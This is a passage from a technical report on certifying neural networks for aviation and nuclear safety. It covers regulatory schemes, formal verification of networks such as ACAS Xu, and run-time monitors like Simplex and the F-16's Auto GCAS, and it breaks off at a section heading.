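EASA's guidance covers only networks whose weights developers freeze before approval. A frozen network can still go out of date. An airport may repaint its runway or build a solar farm beside it, so that new pictures of it differ from the training data. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to monitor performance in service. In its runway example, EASA suggests comparing the system's output with satellite navigation and the airport's radio beam, and recording any disagreements.

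Those recordings are ideal for retraining, but retraining produces a different network. In conventional software, an engineer who changes one limit can use trace data to find the affected tests. Retraining may alter every weight, and no trace data show which pictures the network will now treat differently. Suppose the old version made mistakes on 100 of 10,000 test pictures, and the new version corrects 50 of these but makes 30 new mistakes. The new version is better overall, with 80 mistakes, but if all 30 new ones occur at the same airport, pilots there are worse off.

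Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, conclude that once the network is frozen, "any changes will reopen the entire qualification process". EASA's scheme is less drastic, because it ties the repeated work to the kind of change:

| Change | Example | Main work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Another airport | Collecting and labelling data for the new conditions, training results, verification |
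| Function | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Nearly everything |
| Training software | A newer version of the learning program | Training, verification and conversion, but no new data |
| Processor | A new flight computer | Conversion and testing on that computer |

Even a small change that involves retraining requires the developers to verify the whole network again. Experience with the old version counts as evidence for the new one only to the extent that an assessor is confident the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues showed that this confidence can greatly affect the amount of testing needed. An assessor should ask for a list of every test case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not, and should check that the developers have not reused the test set across so many versions that its results are no longer reliable.

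### The rules being written for aviation

Alongside the assurance level, EASA gives each application an AI level based on how much authority the system has. Daedalean's display is level 1A. The other examples in the table are invented.

| AI level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supplies information | Showing deviation from the approach path |
| 1B | It also suggests decisions | Advising the pilot to abandon the landing |
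| 2A | It carries out set tasks under the pilot's full oversight | Steering the approach while the pilot watches |
| 2B | It shares tasks with the pilot and the division can change in flight | Taking over the speed when the pilot is busy |
| 3A | It decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Landing a drone under remote supervision |
| 3B | It decides and acts with nobody supervising | Landing a drone alone |

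The two scales measure different things. A system with no authority at all can still contribute to a hazardous failure if pilots believe it.

The 2024 concept paper covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August. Neither document is binding. Formal rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply them to the regulations for each part of aviation. The second proposal matters more to an aircraft manufacturer because it will connect them to the rules for approving a design. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal in a summary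 of its work for a September 2026 conference.

Industry is writing the detailed standard. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce a single document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first version covers only frozen networks trained on labelled examples. It keeps the conventional hazard assessment and excludes any component that this assessment places above level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with the next meeting on 7 December 2026 and a target of 31 December. Supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

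The frozen networks covered by the first version of the standard can be deterministic, although the same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates learned systems, which are frozen, from learning systems, which keep changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. Authorities can also set conditions project by project. According to Daedalean, which applied for approval of a traffic-detection system in December 2021, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a Certification Review Item the following April. Authorities use these documents to set out how they will treat something the existing rules do not cover.

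*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report released in June 2026, suggests that the Americans also have much left to do. It covers work from 2021 to 2024 and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with it. The report does not change FAA policy, and applicants cannot use it as a means of compliance.

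### Nuclear plants and general industry

Nuclear regulators have published principles but no equivalent of learning assurance. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advised developers to start from existing nuclear safety engineering and to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much it does without a person. They also stressed that the design of the rest of the plant can limit the harm from a failure. The paper creates no new requirements, and a neural network in a reactor protection system would still have to meet the ordinary rules on quality, independence and common-cause failure.

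Plant owners have begun with uses far removed from reactor control. Diablo Canyon in California started installing a generative AI tool in late 2024 to help staff search technical documents. There is little reason to use a network for a simple trip. The pressure rule at Darlington fits in a three-row table, and a network trained to imitate it would be harder to check and no better.

A network might be more useful for a trip that depends on many measurements, such as the pattern of power across the core. Testers could run it on tens of thousands of simulated accidents, as they could any other trip function, to support a claim of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. But Sizewell B's safety case also relied on comparing the code with its specification line by line. The case for a network trained only on examples would lack that comparison, so it would depend entirely on how closely the simulated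 accidents matched real ones.

The general standard IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. People often cite this as a ban on neural networks, but the entry concerns programs that try to correct faults in a running system, and "not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique must justify it. A technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469 (2024), is more helpful. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

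- Class I, which developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II, which does not fully meet those standards, but for which developers can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties.
- Class III, for which no adequate methods are known.

TR 5469 separately considers how a system uses the AI, since a network that makes a safety decision needs more scrutiny than one that only helps engineers during development. A small frozen network with a complete specification might belong in class I. The runway network would be in class II at best, and its developers would have to argue that their data and tests make up for the missing requirements. TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a certificate cannot be based on it alone.

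### How far the existing rules can stretch

EASA and the SAE and EUROCAE committee want to extend the existing rules to less critical uses first. The rest of the aircraft's safety process stays the same, and the new methods apply only inside a clearly bounded component. Manufacturers and authorities then gain experience where a mistake does limited harm. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as wanting to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Refusing all such uses could also reduce safety, because a traffic detector that misses some aircraft may still spot others that the pilot would have missed.

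One objection to going further is that data can never replace requirements in the most critical equipment. EASA acknowledges that the opacity of trained models makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. Arithmetic supports the objection at level A. Ten million hours at level C without a serious error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is no more than 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. For conventional software, authorities fill that gap with evidence of how people turned requirements into code, but a trained network has no such evidence.

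Written requirements can also be wrong, as Ariane 5 and Qantas flight 72 showed. But in both cases investigators could identify the faulty assumption or algorithm, and engineers could correct it and check what else the correction affected. After an accident caused by the runway network, engineers could retrain it with more pictures, but they would find it much harder to show that they had removed the cause and introduced nothing worse.

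Starting at level C is therefore reasonable, provided nobody treats a good record there as a route to level A. Daedalean once planned to certify its landing guidance at level C in 2023 and upgrade it to level B in 2024 for use in an emergency system that would control the aircraft directly, but EASA's 2024 paper still excluded level B. An assessor should also check that a low-criticality use stays low-criticality. If pilots come to rely on an advisory display and look outside less, its failures become more severe even though the network has not changed.

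Research on level A, the highest level, continues. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) applies an approach called Overarching Properties to a learned system at that level. An applicant must argue for three properties, rather than follow a fixed list of tasks such as tracing and coverage. The written description of the intended behaviour must be right and complete, the implementation must match it, and anything the implementation does beyond it must cause no unacceptable harm. This would let developers of a network offer evidence suited to networks, but they would still have to describe completely what counts as a runway and show that whatever else the network had learned from its pictures would cause no unacceptable harm.

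## Proving properties of a neural network mathematically

Testing a network on any number of pictures gives only statistical evidence about its behaviour on the rest. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as Astrée's did for the A340's flight-control code. A computer can now often find such a proof in seconds for a small network with a few physical inputs.

A verifier is a program that searches for these proofs. It takes a network with frozen weights, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have for every input in the set. For a collision-avoidance network, the set might be every encounter with an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing, and the property might be that the network never advises continuing on course. The verifier reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that time ran out. When a property fails, the verifier supplies a counterexample,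 which anyone can check by running the network on it, but there is no equally quick way to check a report that a property holds.

### A proof by hand

Engineers write relu(z) for the operation that replaces a node's total z with 0 if it is negative. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = relu(a − b) − relu(a + b)

Suppose that y must never exceed 0. The simplest method tracks ranges, as Astrée does. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first relu lies between 0 and 1. The second lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the ranges puts y between −2 and 1, which is true but does not prove the requirement. For y to reach 1, a would have to be 1 in the first relu and 0 in the second. The method does not rule this out because the ranges don't record that both nodes take the same a as input.

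Most leading verifiers keep some of that connection by bounding each relu above and below with straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So y is at most (a − b + 1)/2 − (a + b), which simplifies to (1 − a − 3b)/2 and cannot exceed 1/2. This bound is tighter but still doesn't prove the property.

The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the first node is on or off:

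| Case | relu(a − b) | relu(a + b) | y | Upper limit of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is at least b | a − b | a + b | −2b | 0 |
| a is less than b | 0 | a + b | −(a + b) | 0 |

Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, so a cancels in the first row and the proof is complete.

The second node needed no split, because a + b is never negative. Good bounds reduce the number of cases to check by settling nodes like this one. Each unsettled node can double that number, so 300 of them could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. In practice, verifiers compute bounds, split only the undecided cases, and compute bounds again.

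If a network has few inputs, the verifier can split their ranges into small intervals instead. Dividing the ranges of a and b into steps of 0.01 would lower the simple range bound on y to 0.01, but no step size would lower it to exactly 0. A requirement that allows a small margin is therefore much easier to prove.

### ACAS Xu

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The size was a concern because certified flight computers have little memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

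Each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height has its own network. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's direction and heading, and the two speeds. It scores five options (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

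These networks were suited to mathematical proof because they were small and engineers could write requirements for them in feet and degrees. The original table also provided correct answers for comparison. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the cases between them untested.

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, also called Reluplex, and tried it on ten properties, including these:

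| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching | Holds on all 42 networks tried | 8 hours |
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Holds on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1 network, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
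| After "weak left", with ample time before the heights meet, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Fails on the 1 network tried | 11 hours |
| Never a strong turn when there is ample time before the heights meet | No answer on the 1 network tried | |

Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for the bounds to settle all the others.

The two failures led to different decisions. The "weak left" counterexample was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The 35 failures came from a strong tendency to repeat the previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers reported that this behaviour was acceptable, which implies that the property was wrong. They may well be right, but they made this validation decision after the network had failed. A certifier should ask for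 the reasons in writing, since developers can eliminate any failure by withdrawing the requirement.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

These proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of the additions can also change the answer, and different processors add in different orders. The verification tool Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it could not guarantee a correct result.

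Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can undermine a real-number proof in practice. They found pairs of nearly identical images for which a verifier had ruled out any change in the network's answer, yet the running network gave two different answers. These were borderline cases that they had deliberately searched for. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave properly when computed exactly but differently on a particular combination of hardware and software. Every verifier they tested missed the difference. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but a manufacturer that buys a trained network from a supplier needs more than a real-number proof to rule out tampering.

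Aircraft developers can deal with most of the rounding problem by fixing the processor and the order of the arithmetic. They can then calculate the largest possible rounding error and prove each property with a margin greater than that. For example, if rounding can shift a score by at most 0.001, they can prove that the right advice always wins by more than 0.002. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes a third approach, verifying the network's code instead of the formula.

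### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 13 tools and 24 regular sets in July 2026, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

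| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Recognising objects while the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
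| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Sorting photographs with a small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Sorting photographs with a large older network | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. The winning tool and two others settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. The property being checked holds in 139 of the problems and fails in 47.

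The number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled all 18 problems for the network with 138 million weights, though some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their arithmetic is harder to bound. On the traffic-sign problems, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties. The organisers of several sets removed the easiest problems, so the percentages are not failure rates for networks in general.

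The share of test pictures for which a proof exists is more useful to a certifier. One network in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, sorted 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent, a verifier could prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

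Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place, and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. A clean record is informative only if the test problems allow mistakes to be caught. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The people who set these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

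A verifier used in place of tests would therefore need to be qualified as a tool, unless it also produced a proof that a small separate program could check. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs. In 2026 they adopted a new format for stating problems, which allows one property to refer to several networks. This could help with retraining, because developers could check whether a retrained network ever gives a different answer from the old one within a stated range of inputs.

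### Proofs about the network and the vehicle together

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. None of them proves that aircraft following the advice will avoid colliding, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. To prove that, engineers have to analyse the network and the equations of motion together as a closed loop.

One method, reachability analysis, starts with a box containing every possible initial state, such as a range of positions and speeds. The verifier bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in the box, then uses the equations of motion to bound the states the vehicle could be in a moment later. It draws a new box around those states and repeats the process. If no box touches an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period analysed. If a later box also fits inside the first, the vehicle is safe indefinitely, because the same boxes cover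 everything that follows.

The boxes tend to grow. Suppose that an aircraft is up to 10 feet above or below its target and that the controller removes half of the error every second. After one second the error is at most 5 feet. But a verifier that bounds the error and the correction separately allows up to 10 feet either way for the error and 5 for the correction, and adds them to get 15. After ten seconds its box extends 577 feet either way, while the real error is at most about a hundredth of a foot.

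*Closing the Loop* (2026) divides current methods into two families. One analyses the network and the motion separately, which works for larger networks but makes the relationship between the two harder to track. The other preserves that relationship by putting both into a single optimisation problem. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method that turns failed reachability proofs into constraints for repairing the controller.

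The other main method uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that proves an ordinary control loop stable. Developers train a second network to supply the function, and a verifier searches for any state from which its value does not fall. They add each counterexample to the training data, then retrain and check again. According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), exact verification scales to systems with six to twelve state variables, the numbers that describe the vehicle's motion. Verification can be slow. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that the function always falls for a quadrotor drone that moves in only two dimensions took five to eight minutes on a graphics processor and one to two hours on an ordinary one.

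Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, applied a related idea to a full quadrotor model with ten states. They trained a controller together with a measure of the distance between two flight paths, and proved that any two paths within a ten-dimensional region get steadily closer. Training took less than ten minutes. The proof checks 2ⁿ corner cases for n states, which is 1,024 for ten states but about a billion for 30. An airliner model that includes actuators, filters and structural bending can easily have 30 states.

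All of these proofs depend on accurate equations of motion. In the competition's Lyapunov problems, a small neural network replaces the equations of a quadrotor, so the winner's 80 correct answers apply to that network. Developers would still need flight tests to validate the model, as they do for a conventional autopilot.

### Images have no written requirement

"Advise a turn when an intruder is within this range" can be written as an inequality in feet, but "this image shows a runway" cannot be written as an inequality because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a runway. An aircraft with such a rule could use it instead of the network.

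Image verifiers therefore usually start from one labelled picture and prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount, such as 1 part in 255. Such a proof rules out a kind of erratic behaviour that testers could easily miss, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. If a network mistakes a motorway for a runway, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version of that picture.

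The pixel changes covered by these proofs are also small compared with those in flight. When an aircraft drifts sideways until the edge of a white marking crosses a pixel, that pixel's value may change by 100 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each proof covers only small variations of an image the developers already have, so they still have to test the network on new runways.

One way to specify requirements for a vision network is to use a physical model of the camera and the scene instead of pixels. Geometry determines where the corners of a runway appear in the picture for each position and angle of the aircraft. Engineers can add this calculation in front of the network and verify the two together. The inputs are then the aircraft's position and angles, so engineers can write a requirement such as "the estimated position is within 10 metres of the true one". NNLander-VeriF, which *Action-Guided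 Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) cites, takes this approach to aircraft landing.

The competition's moving-camera problems also use real geometry, from dense three-dimensional scans of rooms. The winner settled 99 of the 100, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft approaching at 50 metres per second covers that distance in a fifth of a microsecond. To cover a whole approach, a verifier would have to check a great many movements this small or handle much larger ones.

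Another approach is to train a generator that produces realistic pictures from a few numbers. In the taxiing problems, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to a controller that reads images creates a single network with four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator cannot produce one.

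Both replies replace a question about all possible pictures with a question about whether a model resembles the world. Authorities already accept that kind of question for automatic landing, but there engineers can compare simulated and real touchdown points in metres. There is no agreed measure of how closely generated pictures of a runway must resemble real ones before a network's behaviour on the generated pictures is good evidence of its behaviour on real ones. Until there is, these proofs can add to flight testing but not replace much of it.

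Developers can also prove that a network meets partial requirements, which do not define the right answer. The problems Collins Aerospace supplied on the remaining life of aircraft parts included properties such as monotonicity, which requires the prediction to move in the expected direction as the measurements change. Engineers can state this requirement without knowing the true remaining life. For the runway network, they could require the detected corners to shift ten pixels to the right when the whole picture does. A network that violates this requirement is definitely faulty, but a network could satisfy it and still mistake a motorway for the runway.

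## Placing a learned controller behind a certified monitor

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network always gives safe commands can still limit the effects of unsafe ones. They let the network control the vehicle and add a run-time monitor, a much simpler program that checks how close the vehicle is to danger. If the vehicle gets too close, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. The certification authority can then concentrate on the monitor and the backup instead of the network. Reactor protection is an older form of the same idea, since the trip logic drops the control rods whatever the ordinary control system is doing.

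### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this run-time assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a safe way to install new control software on equipment already in use. According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and others who helped write aviation's standard on the subject, Sha later summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

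*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that each system needs its own switching rule. To set the rule, engineers use a tool such as a Lyapunov function to find the states from which the backup can bring the vehicle to safety. The monitor leaves the network in control only if the vehicle will still be in one of those states at the next check, even after the worst command the network could give. The safety proof therefore holds for any network, even an untrained one.

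Adding the monitor reduces performance. If engineers can prove only a small safe region for the backup, the monitor will take over in many situations that were not dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. They verified several backups and had the robot choose among them as conditions changed, so that the learned controller could operate in more situations.

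### A monitor for braking

Suppose that a learned controller is driving a vehicle at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the monitor detects the danger. The distance needed to stop is

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The monitor must therefore act while at least 44 metres remain. If it acts at 43 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3 metres per second.

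This calculation treats every figure as exact. The table adds realistic allowances one at a time, each on top of those above it:

| Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 44.0 m |
| The learned controller may be accelerating at 3 m/s² until the brakes take hold | 46.5 m |
| The true speed may be 5 per cent higher than the measured speed | 50.9 m |
| The distance sensor may read 2 metres too long | 52.9 m |
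| On a wet road the brakes may manage only 4 m/s² | 64.6 m |

The final distance is nearly 50% longer than the first. A learned controller that starts braking gently at 60 metres is behaving correctly, since it needs to slow at only 3.3 m/s². But a monitor set to 64.6 metres would always brake hard before the controller started braking.

Sensor noise also causes false alarms. If the monitor checks ten times a second and one check in a million wrongly indicates danger, the vehicle will make a needless emergency stop about once every 28 hours. Designers could require three bad checks in a row, which would almost eliminate these alarms if the errors were independent. But waiting 0.2 seconds for two more checks adds at least another 4 metres to the stopping distance.

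If the monitor stops a car needlessly, the car behind may crash into it. In an aircraft, a needless intervention can be far worse, as the 737 MAX accidents and Qantas flight 72 showed. Engineers should therefore classify false activation as a failure condition in its own right.

### What has to be certified

The main aviation standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. Its committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, but it may also suit parts of crewed ones. It calls the unverified part the "complex function" and sets requirements for everything around it. In the braking example, they would apply like this:

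| Part | Its job | What developers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and input checks | Measure speed and distance, and reject impossible readings | Errors stay within the allowances in the calculation |
| Monitor | Compares the distance left with the distance needed | It detects every approach to danger in time |
| Switch | Connects either the learned controller or the backup | Exactly one of them is in control at any moment, and changing over does no harm |
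| Backup | Brakes | It stops the vehicle from every state in which the monitor may call on it |
| Learned controller | Drives | It cannot interfere with the other parts |

Developers do not have to trace the learned controller's behaviour to requirements, measure its structural coverage or prove anything about its weights. The monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. If a wrong command could be catastrophic, all three need level A. The method keeps the required rigour but applies it to a small program with written requirements.

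The learned controller still has to be reasonably good. If it heads for a catastrophe once in 100 flight hours, the protective parts may fail on no more than one in ten million of those occasions to meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it did so only once in 10,000 hours, they could fail on one in 100,000. F3269 accordingly advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor design. These calculations also assume that the controller and the protective parts fail independently, which is doubtful if the fog that causes the controller's errors also degrades the monitor's sensors.

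Developers must also work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which both the monitor and the backup work. If a drone's monitor has terrain data for a whole country but its backup can recover only above 60 knots, the drone may use its learned controller only above 60 knots. An aircraft with several monitors needs a rule for conflicts between them, because a pull-up that avoids a hill might lead into another aircraft.

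### Filters that change commands as little as possible

Switching to a backup interrupts whatever the vehicle was doing. A safety filter instead changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this approach with Simplex. In the braking example, with no allowances, a vehicle with 30 metres left can stop from 16.3 metres per second. A filter would leave a command for 12 metres per second unchanged but reduce a command for 20 to 16.3.

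Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that make h fall no faster than a fixed multiple of h, so the vehicle slows its approach as it nears the limit and never crosses it. The computer usually has to solve a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the nearest permitted command. Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between commands.

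Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided the optimisation by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The computer finds h by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and taking the smallest margin along the way. The constant β sets how abruptly the backup takes over. With β at 0.01 per foot (an invented figure), the backup has less than 1 per cent of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

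In September 2024 they tested this filter on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 from the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot took the place of the learned controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the boundary of its airspace. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because its real response was more complicated than the modeled one. The formal guarantee applies only to the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

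The filter also began to act some way above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Giving the backup more control would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a filter supervised a neural network on a detailed model of the same aircraft.

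### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-proven run-time monitor in aviation supervises human pilots. The worked example in F3269 is a ground collision avoidance system in which the pilot is the "unassured function", because a licensed pilot may occasionally be disoriented or incapacitated. The F-16's version, Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear.

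The switching rule resembles the one for braking. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses roughly 300 metres of height in a 5-g pull-out, plus about 140 metres for every second it first spends rolling upright. The system has to start the recovery while at least that much height remains.

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would endanger them in combat and tempt them to switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still prevent a collision.

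Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) spent nearly three decades researching automatic ground collision avoidance, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and began flight tests on an F-16D in 2009. The Air Force started fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014. AFRL's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. AFRL also states that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those. It went into the F-35 in 2019, and work to expand and upgrade it continues, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

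The saves are strong evidence that the idea works, since an aircraft diving at the ground without a capable pilot almost always crashes. To calculate a success rate, an assessor would also need to know how often the system failed to act when it should have, and how often it pulled up unnecessarily.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

In December 2022, developers loaded learned agents into the X-62A under the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the Test Pilot School's commandant as calling this the first time that machine-learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path. The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the agents flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two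 aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme.

The agents flew inside a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and that the school left unchanged. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every test was therefore considered low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

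Two pilots were aboard to monitor the agents and switch between them. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the pilots never had to take over, although officials would not say how many dogfights the agents won. With 95 per cent confidence, twenty-one flights without a takeover show only that pilots would need to take over on fewer than about 1 flight in 7, and the agents kept changing. The flights support their stated purpose, which was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely, but they are weak evidence about the agents themselves. The final backup was also a human pilot, which an uncrewed aircraft will not have.

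The tasks have since become harder. An upgrade of the aircraft's sensors and computers was under way by December 2025, and in February 2026 *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) described trials of agents that dodge missiles. In April an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel series of trials tested an outside supplier's agent and stricter rules for keeping the aircraft within limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

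In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot take back control with a switch. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how far to trust combat AI. The Air Force received more than 30 proposals for the three research scenarios it had planned to choose for X-62A flights in 2027 and 2028, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

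### The case for approval by this route

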